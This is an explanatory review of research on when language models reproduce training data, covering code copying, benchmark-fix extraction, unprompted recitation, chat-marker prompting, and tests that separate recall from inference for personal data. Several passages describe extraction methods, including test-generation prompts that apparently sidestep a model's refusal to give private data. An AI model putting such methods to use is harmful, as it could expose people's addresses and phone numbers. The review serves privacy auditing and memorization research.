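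### When the surrounding code is itself public

A programmer can create a matching prompt of 250 tokens by copying part of a public project. Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) tested this case with GPT-4 in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*. They used 6,917 Java methods from popular repositories with copyleft licences, which restrict how people may distribute derived code. GPT-4 had to write each method five times, first from only its signature (its name, inputs and output type) and a descriptive comment, then with the rest of the original class as well.

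A plagiarism detector scored each answer by the share of tokens that matched the original, and the researchers treated a score above 0.7 as suspicious. The average score of the five answers exceeded 0.7 for 1.48% of methods when the prompt had only the signature and comment, and for 9.73% when it also had the rest of the class. Using the highest of the five scores instead of the average, the figures were 3.35% and 19.50%.

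GitHub observed the reverse in existing applications, but its employees were presumably extending their own files, whereas GPT-4 received classes that were probably in its training data.

Even very plain context raised the share of suspicious methods from 4.12% to 9.66%. Colombo and colleagues added only the class's getters and setters, which are tiny methods that read or change a single value. They tested only methods that had already looked suspicious when GPT-4 saw the whole class, including the getters and setters, so the effect on an average method is probably smaller.

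The rest of a class also helps a model work out what the missing method should do, so memorization is not the only explanation. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4 closely reproduced a method called getSpeakerBytes only when it had the class. Methods with names like this often come in families that are nearly identical except for a field name, so the class may well have supplied the pattern. All the methods in the study existed by the end of 2020, so telling recall from inference would require a comparison with classes written after GPT-4's training.

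Colombo and colleagues worry that when a programmer accepts a copied suggestion, the copy becomes part of the context and makes the next suggestion more likely to be a copy too. If so, the two findings about context can apply to the same file in turn. The model is first prone to quote because the file is nearly empty, and then because the file contains text that matches its training data. GitHub's low overall rate of quotation suggests that this rarely continues for long in professional work.

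### Copies that a text filter misses

All these tests compare text, but code can do the same thing in different words. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for cases where a model reproduces the logic of a training function without its wording. They took functions from the training data of four open models and kept those whose logic an owner might want to protect, such as hard-coded business rules. Each prompt was a function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it.

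A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on a set of test inputs, and the two counted as equivalent if they behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs. To exclude functions that any competent model would write, the researchers also required a reference model to fail the same test. The reference was a closely related model, usually an earlier stage of the same model, that had not yet trained on the data.

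Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions passed all these conditions but shared too little text with the original for a textual test to flag them. Near-verbatim copies made up 0.3% to 1.0%, with the same kind of control. For OLMo 3 32B, text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the execution test detected. In one example, the model reproduced a function's hard-coded values for particular cities in completely restructured code.

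The control is imperfect, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge, because the target models had also trained on other code in the meantime and may have become better at programming. Still, the result limits what we can conclude from GitHub's finding of almost no matches inside existing applications. GitHub's finding shows that Copilot rarely copied the text of public code there, but not how often it copied the logic.

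### Short prompts that name their target

A nearly empty prompt can still point to one particular passage. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public repositories, each with the fix a human programmer wrote. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the prompts that led three models to reproduce such fixes or details of them.

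When asked for a problem's text and fix with only its identifier, Gemini 3 Flash gave an answer that included the corrected pattern for validating usernames and the right line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 received an identifier and the problem's topic, and quoted a two-line comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 received an identifier and a few words from the problem description.

OpenAI slightly overstates the match when it describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact fix. The model got the file, method and condition right, but it put the new check at the top of the method, a few lines above where the human fix has it. The hint, that the code should not query the database when the username is missing, also comes close to describing the solution. The comment that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted is better evidence of memorization, because a description of the problem does not determine the wording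 of a comment.

OpenAI found these prompts by giving GPT-5 the problem and its fix and letting it vary its approach over 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 did not give away too much of the answer. The examples show what a persistent tester can obtain rather than what a programmer would encounter by accident. They also show that a prompt's length is a poor measure of how much it narrows the possibilities. An identifier of a few tokens probably appears beside the problem and its fix in published copies of the benchmark, so it can be as specific as a far longer prefix.

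Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, tried to extract personal data without quoting any training document in their prompts. They asked five commercial models to write functions for realistic applications that handle details such as addresses or passwords, then to write tests for those functions, which need example values. This method avoids asking directly for private data, which a model might refuse to give. It produced an average of 92.6 confirmed leaks, up to 2.56 times as many as earlier methods.

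"Confirmed" means that a GitHub search found the string in public code and two researchers judged it to be real personal information. A search hit does not prove that the model learned the string there, because the training data of commercial models is secret. The prompts also included fragments of realistic private data to steer the models away from placeholders such as "John Doe". Ge and colleagues added fragments from leaks they had confirmed in earlier runs. Some of these fragments may have supplied part of the answer.

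## The case that text models recite when given almost no prompt

Text models, like code models, recite training data when given almost no prompt. A code model that does this at the top of a file may just be predicting the usual opening, but ordinary writing has fewer standard openings.

Some of this recitation is correct prediction. If one page makes up a thousandth of the documents in the training data, a model given no prompt should write that page about once in a thousand tries. Researchers have reported that sparse prompts also bring out rare text and the kind of training data that developers usually keep private, which is stronger evidence of recitation.

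Studies of sparse prompts don't all count the same thing, and people often confuse verbatim recitation, near-copies and topical habits. A near-copy keeps the content of a training passage but changes details, such as the numbers in a maths problem. A topical habit is a tendency to return to the same subject or format without repeating any passage, so it isn't reproduction. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) makes a similar division and reports that GPT-2's output often contained verbatim copies, paraphrases and borrowed ideas.

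### What GPT-2 wrote without a prompt

In their 2020 attack on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues generated three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long. For the first set, they gave the model only the marker that starts a text and sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. This was enough to produce the whole MIT licence, but the output was repetitive, and several hundred samples were copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site.

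The second set also had no prompt, but the researchers raised the temperature, which evens out the probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often. They started it at ten times the normal value and lowered it to normal over the first 20 tokens. The high starting temperature let the model begin in unusual ways, and lowering it made the model less likely to depart from a memorized passage once it had started one. For the third set, they prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages they collected separately from GPT-2's training data.

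The researchers then ranked each set of samples in six ways to find the copies. Most of the rankings compared the probability GPT-2 gave a sample with another measure of how predictable the text was. One used a standard compression program. If GPT-2 assigns a text a high probability but the program can hardly shrink it, the text is probably memorized and not just repetitive. The researchers searched the web for 100 highly ranked samples from each of the 18 combinations of set and ranking, and OpenAI confirmed the matches against the training data.

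Of these 1,800 candidates, 604 contained memorized text: 191 from the first set, 140 from the second and 273 from the third. GPT-2 produced more than half of the 604 with no prompt and the rest with a prompt of at most ten tokens. These counts don't show how often GPT-2 recites, because the researchers chose candidates that looked memorized.

Besides licences, GPT-2 reproduced 109 pieces of news, 79 log files or error reports and 32 sets of contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals. It also reproduced a random 36-character identifier that occurred in a single training document. GPT-2 also joined unrelated fragments. One sample described a real murder from 2013 but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer.

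Carlini and colleagues also found that repeating the same short prompt did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 passages in the third set. When they supplied all the text that came before the memorized part, they could reproduce nearly all of them. Evidently, the model had first reached each passage by happening to write words that led into it, which then worked like a longer prompt. If so, sampling with sparse prompts can find many passages, but it is a poor way to get a particular one.

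Adding a few words to a prompt can greatly increase how much a model recites. When the researchers prompted GPT-2 with "3.14159" and decoded greedily, it got the first 25 digits of pi right. When they prompted it with "pi is 3.14159", it got the first 799 right.

### How much unprompted text is copied

To measure how often a model recites, researchers have to check all of its output, not just suspicious samples. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues did this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), using 1.5-billion-parameter models they trained on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. They generated 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens from each model with no prompt and counted a token as memorized if it was part of a verbatim match of at least 50 tokens.

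They trained one model on the original C4 and two on versions from which they had removed repeated text. For one version, they removed documents nearly identical to another document. For the other, they removed any span of 50 or more tokens that had already occurred elsewhere.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
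| Near-identical documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated spans removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

The model trained on the original data copied between one in 65 and one in 50 of its output tokens from that data. Removing duplicates cut this rate by a factor of 6 to 14, so most unprompted recitation in this experiment came from repeated text. C4's creators had already removed some duplicates, but one 61-word sentence about wedding design still occurred more than 61,000 times.

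Other models copied at similar or higher rates. In about 200,000 sequences generated by GPT-Neo 1.3B, more than 5% of the tokens were part of long matches with its training data. The figure was 1.38% for the samples published by the developers of GROVER, a model that writes news articles. Barmina and colleagues tested four pairs of model and training data in 2026. In three of them, generation with no prompt or a single common word reproduced about as much text as matching prompts did, or more, though most of it was duplicated boilerplate.

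This is good evidence of verbatim recitation, because the spans are long and the researchers checked them against the training data. It is weaker evidence of harm, because Lee and colleagues counted a phone number and a stock phrase the same way. They also noticed that much of the copied text was fairly innocuous.

Removing duplicates also didn't stop copying when the prompt matched the training data. All three models, including the two trained on deduplicated data, copied the true continuation more often when prompted with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated example than with those of a unique one. For duplicated training examples, the model trained on the original data came close to the true continuation more than 40% of the time.

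### Why chat markers work as a prompt

A chat model receives a conversation as one text. Special markers show where the user's turn begins, where it ends and where the model's answer starts. Developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training, when they train a base model further on example conversations.

These markers therefore point to a particular part of the training data. The marker that starts a text can precede almost any document, but the marker that opens a user's turn appears only in the post-training data. If the prompt ends with that marker, the most likely continuation is something a user says in the post-training examples. A prompt of a few tokens can thus be quite specific about the source of the text without giving a topic. The benchmark identifiers that OpenAI used to extract programming fixes probably work in much the same way.

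Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, built a training set by giving Llama 3 chat models only the markers that come before a user's message. The models wrote a user's question, and the researchers sent each question back in the normal format to get an answer. This produced 4 million question-answer pairs without any example questions to start from. A Llama 3 base model trained on some of these pairs performed comparably to Meta's own chat model on some tasks.

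The Magpie questions covered a wide range of topics, so the markers did not just produce a few famous texts. Xu, Jiang and colleagues could not tell how many of the questions were copies, because Meta has not published its post-training data. They suggested that the models retain an "implicit memorization" of the kinds of questions they saw, and left the idea for later research. Their experiment alone shows that the models tend to write questions like those in post-training, but not whether any of them are copies.

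Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using OLMo 2, whose developers have published its post-training data. They sampled many times from the 13-billion-parameter version, prompting it with the marker that starts a text and the marker that opens a user's turn. For each sample, they looked for the closest of the 939,000 question-and-answer pairs from the first stage of post-training.

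They first compared the texts character by character:

$$\text{similarity}(A, B) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(A, B)}{\max(|A|, |B|)}$$

Here $\text{edits}(A, B)$ is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn text $A$ into text $B$, and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are their lengths. Of 100,000 samples, almost none reached 0.9, the usual threshold for a near-copy.

They then generated a million samples and compared them with training examples using embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A score of 1 means two lists are identical. Barbero and colleagues counted a sample as memorized if it scored at least 0.95 against some training example. They conservatively estimated that character matching undercounts memorized samples by a factor of ten.

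One sample shows why the two measures disagree. It asks for the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$ and gives five options. A training example asks the same question. Both list the correct answer, 5184, as the fifth option, but their four wrong options differ. The embedding score is 0.986, while the character score is only 0.699.

This sample is very likely a near-copy of the training example. The best evidence is that both worked solutions have lost their exponents, so that $6^4$ appears as 64. A model solving the problem afresh would probably not make that mistake, though it could have learned it from another copy of the same problem.

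Another sample repeats the question from a training example about discounted saris, including its odd grammar, but gets the arithmetic wrong. The model had evidently memorized the question and generated its own worked answer.

### Whether similar meaning proves memorization

The examples near the threshold are harder to judge. In one sample, Emily was 54 inches tall last year and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the closest training example, she was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister. The pair scores 0.95 and counts as memorized. Another sample is about people sharing a 16-slice pizza, and its closest training example has 24 slices and no names. That pair scores 0.94 and doesn't count.

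The Emily problem looks like a near-copy. Another sample that scores 0.95 is a list of equations, but none of them matches those in the training example. The two lists share only stock phrases such as "Solve this plz". The model has clearly learned that template, but training data like this may contain it many times, so the match is poor evidence that the model memorized this particular example.

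Barbero and colleagues set the 0.95 threshold by hand after looking at examples. They did not report how often the model's output would reach 0.95 against similar questions that the model had never seen. School maths problems take a limited number of forms, so two people writing them independently would sometimes produce close matches. Without that comparison, the share of samples above the threshold does not separate near-copies from questions that merely follow a common pattern.

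In 1,000 samples from each prompt, the average score of the closest match was 0.892 with the chat markers and 0.857 with only the marker that starts a text. This supports the claim that chat markers steer the model towards post-training data, but scores were already high without them.

For verbatim text, Cooper and colleagues set their threshold so that only 0.1% of their non-member passages would pass it. This made the threshold far higher for 10-token suffixes than for 50-token ones. Until someone runs a similar test for embeddings, nobody can tell whether a threshold of 0.95 is strict or lenient.

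Similarity in meaning can also be ambiguous even when researchers know that a model has memorized the text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that reduced exact recitation in Pythia 2.8B. At one setting, the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the true continuation but didn't match it exactly rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of these may be copies that the method turned into paraphrases, but the paper notes that the measure can't by itself distinguish leaked information from ordinary similarity.

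The estimate of at least ten times also depends on the use of character matching over whole samples, which gave a low score to a recited question followed by a new answer. A search for long matches would not penalize the new answer, although it would miss many short questions. The finding is a good reason not to rely on whole-sample character matching, but it doesn't show that every verbatim measure misses nine-tenths of memorized text.

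### Questions that the model was never trained to predict

The clearest verbatim copies in Barbero and colleagues' study came from a different model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers had trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The researchers prompted it with the start of the developers' standard template, a few sentences of general instructions that stop just before the problem. This prompt was longer than a pair of markers but contained no information about which problem would follow. Among 100,000 samples, the researchers found several that repeated training questions word for word, including one about dividing one polynomial by another.

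They also measured how probable each training question was before and after reinforcement learning. Many became more probable, with some probabilities rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. The comparison with the earlier model is a useful but partial control, because training on maths problems could make all such problems more probable. A full test would also include questions that the model had not seen.

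It is surprising that models recite these questions at all, because post-training usually teaches a model to predict only the answer. Xu, Jiang and colleagues had already noticed that their method works even on models whose developers leave the questions out of the training objective.

Barbero and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Suppose a training step adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make answer $A$ more probable after question $Q$. To a first approximation, the step changes the log-probability of the question by

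$$\Delta \log P(Q) \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P(Q)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The first gradient is the direction that most increases the probability of the answer, and the second is the direction that most increases the probability of the question. If the two point in broadly similar directions, their product is positive, and learning the answer also makes the question more probable.

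This is possible under the formula, but the researchers call it speculation and did not measure the gradients. The questions may also have come from earlier training. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was much more likely to have memorized an example if its earlier training data contained similar ones, or if its post-training data contained several versions of the same problem. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, repetition seems to matter more than the prompt.

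Barbero and colleagues also trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted samples instead of the original post-training data. It did about as well on most tests, but scored 50% instead of 66% on one that measures how well a model follows instructions. This result may matter to a developer whose advantage lies in its private data, whether or not the samples are copies. But it isn't evidence of memorization, since newly written questions of the same kind could be just as useful.

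### Habits that look like memories

Some models return to the same subjects when the prompt doesn't suggest one. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), Kwon and Zou wrote 36 short prompts that name no topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They collected 256,000 samples from 16 open models in four families, using the prompts without chat markers, and had another model label each sample by subject.

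The output covered many subjects, but the mix differed between model families. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models wrote fiction and other literary text most often, at 9.1%. DeepSeek models wrote about religion more than the others, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

These are topical habits. Kwon and Zou plausibly suggest that Qwen's habit reflects exam questions in its training data, but they did not compare the samples with any training data. A model's topical habits also don't reliably show what it has learned. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of samples, yet Kwon and Zou say it doesn't necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests.

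The prompts were not entirely neutral either. Openings such as "This article presents" led to more text about medicine and biology, presumably because many scientific abstracts begin that way.

The same study contains a possible case of recitation. In 6.8% of samples, the model got stuck repeating a phrase, and some of the phrases contained links to social media accounts. Many of the links did not work, but one Llama sample included a Facebook and an Instagram address that both led to real personal accounts in January 2026.

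Kwon and Zou could not check whether these addresses were in Llama's training data. A working link is some evidence of memorization, especially if the account name is long and unusual, but a model that writes many plausible addresses will sometimes produce a real one by chance. The account owners could suffer the same harm whether the model memorized the address or guessed it.

Chat models return to the same topics more often than base models do. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", from a post-trained model and from its base version. For every request, the post-trained model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did, and named fewer different topics. Its topic was usually fixed before it wrote the first word of its answer.

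A test that relies on a model's confidence can misclassify the model's stated favourite food as a memorized passage. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain Llama 3.1 70B was about each next token. The median uncertainty was 0.02 nats in its own chat answers, compared with 1.74 nats for ordinary web text. Carlini and colleagues had used GPT-2's unusually high confidence as a sign of memorized text. High confidence is a much weaker sign in chat models because they are nearly certain about most of what they write.

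This narrowing seems to come from the post-training data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that output becomes more varied as base models get larger, but less varied as their post-trained versions do. Variety also falls with more post-training examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of OLMo 3 through post-training and reports that the same training method can reduce variety by different amounts, depending on the data.

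Chat markers appear to bring out narrow habits learned in post-training. Kwon and Zou prompted 14 models for a metaphor about time. With chat markers, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the same models' answers also included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

The markers also change how a model responds to a prompt with almost no content. When Kwon and Zou put a phrase such as "Let's think step by step." inside the usual chat format, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted, so someone who types very little into a chat product will often get a request for clarification. Barbero and colleagues extracted training questions because they controlled the markers and could stop before the user's message, which closed products don't normally allow.

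## The case that informative prompts let models infer rather than recall

A sparse prompt contains almost no information about its target, so a long verbatim copy in response is hard to explain without memorization. A detailed prompt, however, may contain the answer or make it easy to guess. Suppose a tester tells a model that Tom Becker's email address is tom.becker@norvik.com and asks for the address of his colleague Maria Fernandez. Any competent model will answer maria.fernandez@norvik.com, whether or not that address occurred in its training data. If it did occur there, the tester may well report a leak, even though the model could have inferred the address from the prompt.

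Some researchers think that much of the reported leakage of personal data is inference from clues in the prompt. If they are right, longer and more specific prompts lead models to reproduce more training data partly because they contain more clues, and the increase overstates how much the models have memorized.

### Memorization and association

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguished two abilities that can leak personal data. In their terms, a model has memorized an address if some sequence from its training data makes it produce the address under greedy decoding. It can associate the address with its owner if an attacker without access to the training data can write a prompt, usually containing the owner's name, that does the same. An attacker targeting a particular person normally knows the name but not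 the text around the address, so the attack depends on association.

They tested GPT-Neo models on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. They left out Enron's own addresses because these followed the format first name, dot, last name, so a model could work them out from the name. When the prompt gave the domain (the part after the @ sign), they also tried a simple rule that guesses an address from the usual formats.

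| What the prompt contained | Correct addresses, GPT-Neo 2.7B | Correct addresses, simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 tokens before the address | 5.47% | – |
| The 200 tokens before the address | 8.80% | – |
| "the email address of", then the name | 0.03% | – |
| The name inside a standard email header | 1.24% | – |
| The name and the domain | 11.77% | 15.75% |
| The name and five example addresses at the same domain | 37.06% | 46.85% |

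The model found the most addresses where they were easiest to guess, and the rule found even more of those. Given only a name in an ordinary sentence, the model found one of 3,238 addresses. Huang and colleagues concluded that these models memorize addresses but are poor at linking them to people, so the risk to any particular person was low. They added that an attacker who already has the text before an address can usually read the address in the same source.

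The email header prompt ended with the same words as another prompt, which found no addresses, but it began with the line "Original Message" that appears above many emails in the data. A model that had linked names to addresses should have done equally well with both prompts, so the header probably helped it recall stretches of text. As a control, Huang and colleagues used the header prompt on the same number of addresses that were absent from the training data. Accuracy fell from 1.24% to 0.19%, which suggests that guessing accounts for only about 15% of the header's success.

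The 8.80% for long prompts is harder to interpret because 243 of the 285 addresses behind it followed a standard format, and the preceding text presumably often contained the owner's name. The other 42 are better evidence of recall.

Larger models did somewhat better. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a 20-billion-parameter model correctly predicted about 3% of email addresses and 1% of phone numbers, although it was good at linking commonsense facts.

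### Counting only what the prompt does not give away

Luo and colleagues argue that a tester should treat a recovered address as memorized only if the prompt did not already contain most of it. They call what passes this condition cue-resistant memorization. The cue is the longest string shared by the prompt $p$ and the target $s$, as a fraction of the target:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

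A cue of 1 means that the prompt contains the whole target. Luo and colleagues ignore punctuation and capital letters, so the name "Maria Fernandez" fully matches "maria.fernandez". They then calculate the hit rate only for cases whose cue is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$HR(\tau) = P\big(\text{the model produces } s \,\big|\, c(s,p) < \tau\big)$$

Luo and colleagues applied this measure to mGPT, a family of multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters, using names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the models' public training data. Given the 100 tokens before an email address, the largest model produced the address 1.08% of the time. The average cue was 0.90 for these hits and 0.50 for the misses. When they kept only the cases with a cue below 0.5, almost no hits remained in any language.

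Phone numbers gave a similar result. The largest model produced 0.23% of them, and the average cue was 0.85 for hits and 0.18 for misses. In many of these cases, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number or an extension that differed from the target by one or two digits.

The hit rate fell to 0.06% with prompts that gave only a person's details, such as "name: Maria Fernandez, email:". Of the largest model's 172 hits, 143 were Gmail addresses, and most of these were the owner's name in a common format. All the phone numbers recovered this way were in Russian, and the email address in each prompt contained the phone number's digits.

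The best evidence for inference comes from a further test on 16,826 examples whose addresses did not occur in the training data. At every cue threshold, the models recovered these addresses about as often as the ones they had trained on. If the models had been recalling addresses, they should have done better on the ones from the training data.

### What a low-cue filter throws away

The filter also removes cases in which a model may have recalled part of an address. For email, Luo and colleagues measure the cue separately for the part before the @ sign, $\ell$, and for the domain without its ending, $d$. They then average the two by length:

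$$c = \frac{|\ell|\,c(\ell,p) + |d|\,c(d,p)}{|\ell| + |d|}$$

A prompt might contain Maria Fernandez's name but not her employer. The name supplies all 14 letters before the @ sign in maria.fernandez@norvik.com, and "norvik" has six, so the cue is at least 14/20, or 0.7. If the model gives the right domain, it has revealed her employer. A threshold of 0.5 would remove this case, although a privacy audit should catch this kind of leak.

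This hardly matters for Gmail addresses, since Gmail is an obvious guess. But 29 of the largest model's 172 hits from personal details were at other domains, with an average cue of 0.78. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, an English model with 6 billion parameters, on the Enron emails. Half of its 28 hits from names were at general providers such as Hotmail. Some of the rest may be lucky guesses, but the cue can't be used to tell which.

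The test on unseen addresses deals with this problem better than the filter does, because a model cannot recall an employer from an address it never trained on. For prompts that contain only personal details, though, a hit rate of 0.06% on 16,826 unseen examples would produce about ten hits per prompt, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The comparison is much stronger for prompts that quote the preceding text, where a hit rate of 1.08% would produce about 180 hits.

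A low cue score does not guarantee that the model recalled the text either. The measure only detects strings shared between the prompt and the output, so it would miss details the model could infer in other ways, such as the next entry in a numbered list or an employer that the prompt describes but does not name.

Luo and colleagues' detailed results also contain a few hits that the cue does not explain, such as a Belarusian email address with a cue of 0 and an English phone number with a cue of 0.20. When they asked the largest model to list addresses or phone numbers, they counted 140 of the addresses and 2,074 of the phone numbers as real, about 0.3% of the output in each case. They consider this leakage negligible, partly because the output often contained public addresses beginning with "info" or "service". The prompt can't have supplied these details, but a model that writes several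 hundred thousand phone numbers will get some right by chance.

All three mGPT models recite little, so they are a poor test of how much a model that recites a lot has memorized. The gap in cue between hits and misses was also smaller for GPT-J (0.77 against 0.55). Luo and colleagues used greedy decoding for the prompts about particular people, which can miss text that sampling would find. Their results are good evidence that earlier studies overstated the leakage of email addresses, but much weaker evidence that models hardly ever memorize personal data. GPT-2 reproduced a random 36-character identifier that appeared in a single document, and it cannot have inferred the identifier because nothing in a prompt would make such a string predictable.

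### Comparing with text the model never trained on

A more general remedy is to run the same test on text that the model cannot have memorized. The comparison between GPT-Neo and GPT-2 on the Pile did this by changing the model. Cooper and colleagues keep the model and change the text, in what they call a matched comparison. Their controls are passages that were not in the training data, with the same kind of text, length, and prompt as the passages under test.

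The simplest example is a request to repeat a passage word for word. OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a post-trained model, correctly repeated the openings of 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data. It did the same for 70.6% of 3,000 entries written after its training cutoff, so the first result is not evidence of memorization. Carlini and colleagues had to exclude such prompts from their 2020 definition of extraction. A matched comparison doesn't need this exclusion, because the prompts raise the reproduction rate for unseen text just as much.

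To decide when a difference is large enough, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a statistical test based on ranks. Each passage gets a score, such as the probability that the model gives its true suffix. The p-value of a passage $s$, tested against $N$ controls, is

$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has memorized Maria Fernandez's address. The auditor finds 99 people with similar addresses that were not in the training data and prompts the model the same way for each. If one of these 99 addresses scores at least as high as Maria's, her p-value is (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02.

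If Maria's address were also a non-member, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come in the top two only 2% of the time. An auditor can therefore say that the model memorized the address if they accept a 5% risk of a false claim, but not if they accept only 1%. With 99 controls the p-value can never be below 0.01, so a stricter standard requires more controls. The risk applies to each address tested, so an auditor who tests thousands should expect some false claims.

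In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B completed unseen 10-token suffixes about a quarter as often as those from its training data, but almost never completed unseen 50-token ones. Cooper and colleagues then applied the conformal test to the probabilities of the same suffixes. They used 5,000 controls and allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so a suffix had to have a higher probability than the fifth-highest control. The threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes but only about one in 110,000 for 50-token suffixes, because unseen text of that length almost never has a probability that high. By this test, after subtracting the false-positive rate, the model had memorized 2.64% of the longer suffixes and 1.06% of the shorter ones, even though it completed far more of the shorter ones exactly.

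The method needs good controls. If they are less predictable than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low and the test will flag too many passages as memorized. If some of them were in the training data, the threshold will be too high. Some texts have no close match. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, which an auditor has to compare with other mysteries or general prose because Doyle will write no new ones. A passage that the test doesn't flag may still be memorized, since a different prompt might elicit it.

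For email addresses, an auditor could avoid the problem with the cue filter by using a matched comparison. The auditor would give the model the names of people in the training data and of people at the same companies who are not in it, then compare the results. Anything the model can infer from a name would help it with both groups, so the auditor would not have to discard any case for being too easy. Huang and colleagues' test on unseen addresses was a simple version of this.

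### Completing passages that were not in the training data

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found that models can complete passages even after those passages have been removed from the training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then took the first 50 tokens of every training document, prompted the models with the first 25, and recorded which passages each model completed exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

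The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. To find out why, Liu and colleagues searched the original data for close variants of a few randomly chosen passages and found near-duplicates in every case. The exact filter had missed these copies because they differed slightly from the deleted passages.

They also tried stricter filters. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. A model trained on the remaining text completed only about 1% of the passages. These were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, whereas models trained with looser filters had completed passages such as famous quotations. As the filter became stricter, the standard GPT-2 XL model, which had trained on different data, completed a larger share of the passages that the filtered models could still complete.

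Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the experiment while training a version of OLMo 2 with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Their model completed 74.4% of the sequences they had removed. This figure is so much higher probably because many of their 1,000 sequences were licences and other boilerplate, which appear on the web in a great many slightly different copies.

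If a model can complete text it never trained on, completing a passage seems to be poor evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues reject this conclusion. They count a passage as part of the training data if the data contained a near-copy of it, so by their definition a model that completes such a passage has memorized it. In their view, Liu and colleagues treated passages as outside the training data without removing the near-duplicates.

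This is a good reply to the claim that extraction is unreliable, but Liu and colleagues mostly made a different point. They had found the near-duplicates themselves, and they concluded that exact matching of token sequences is a poor way to decide what was in the training data. Both groups therefore agree that most of the 40% came from training text, but they disagree about how close a copy has to be to count.

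Liu and colleagues' second experiment makes that question harder. They chose texts too recent for the models to have trained on, including excerpts from a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They then fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 altered copies of each text, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. Cutting the text into short pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed to teach the models the text. Replacing randomly chosen tokens worked very well. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete a text exactly from copies in which about half the tokens were random. Randomly changing the case of letters generally worked too.

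Few similarity measures would count a copy with half its tokens replaced as a near-duplicate, but together the copies contain the whole text. The Apertus models probably learned some canonical works in the same way, despite Goldfish loss.

Neither experiment supports the idea that models often reproduce long passages by inference alone. In ordinary training data, only a small set of easy patterns remained after strict filtering, and in the fine-tuning experiments the researchers had put the information in the training data. But a completed passage doesn't prove that a model trained on a particular document. A model that reproduces a blog post, for example, may have learned it from other sites that quoted it.

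### Secrets that the input already contains

An informative context can also affect what a model memorizes in the first place. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (October 2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with canaries, which are invented training records that each contain a known secret, so that researchers can later check whether the model reveals it.

One study examined supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to write a particular response to a particular input. Training makes the response more probable but does not directly teach the model to predict the input. In one task, the input was a customer's question to a bank, and the response always gave the type of question, the customer's name and a four-digit reference code. The input also included the code in some runs and had "[redacted]" in its place in others.

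After training, Schwarzschild and colleagues hid the code in the input for all the models and ranked the true code among all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the model gave each one. From the true code's rank $r$ they calculated its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r$$

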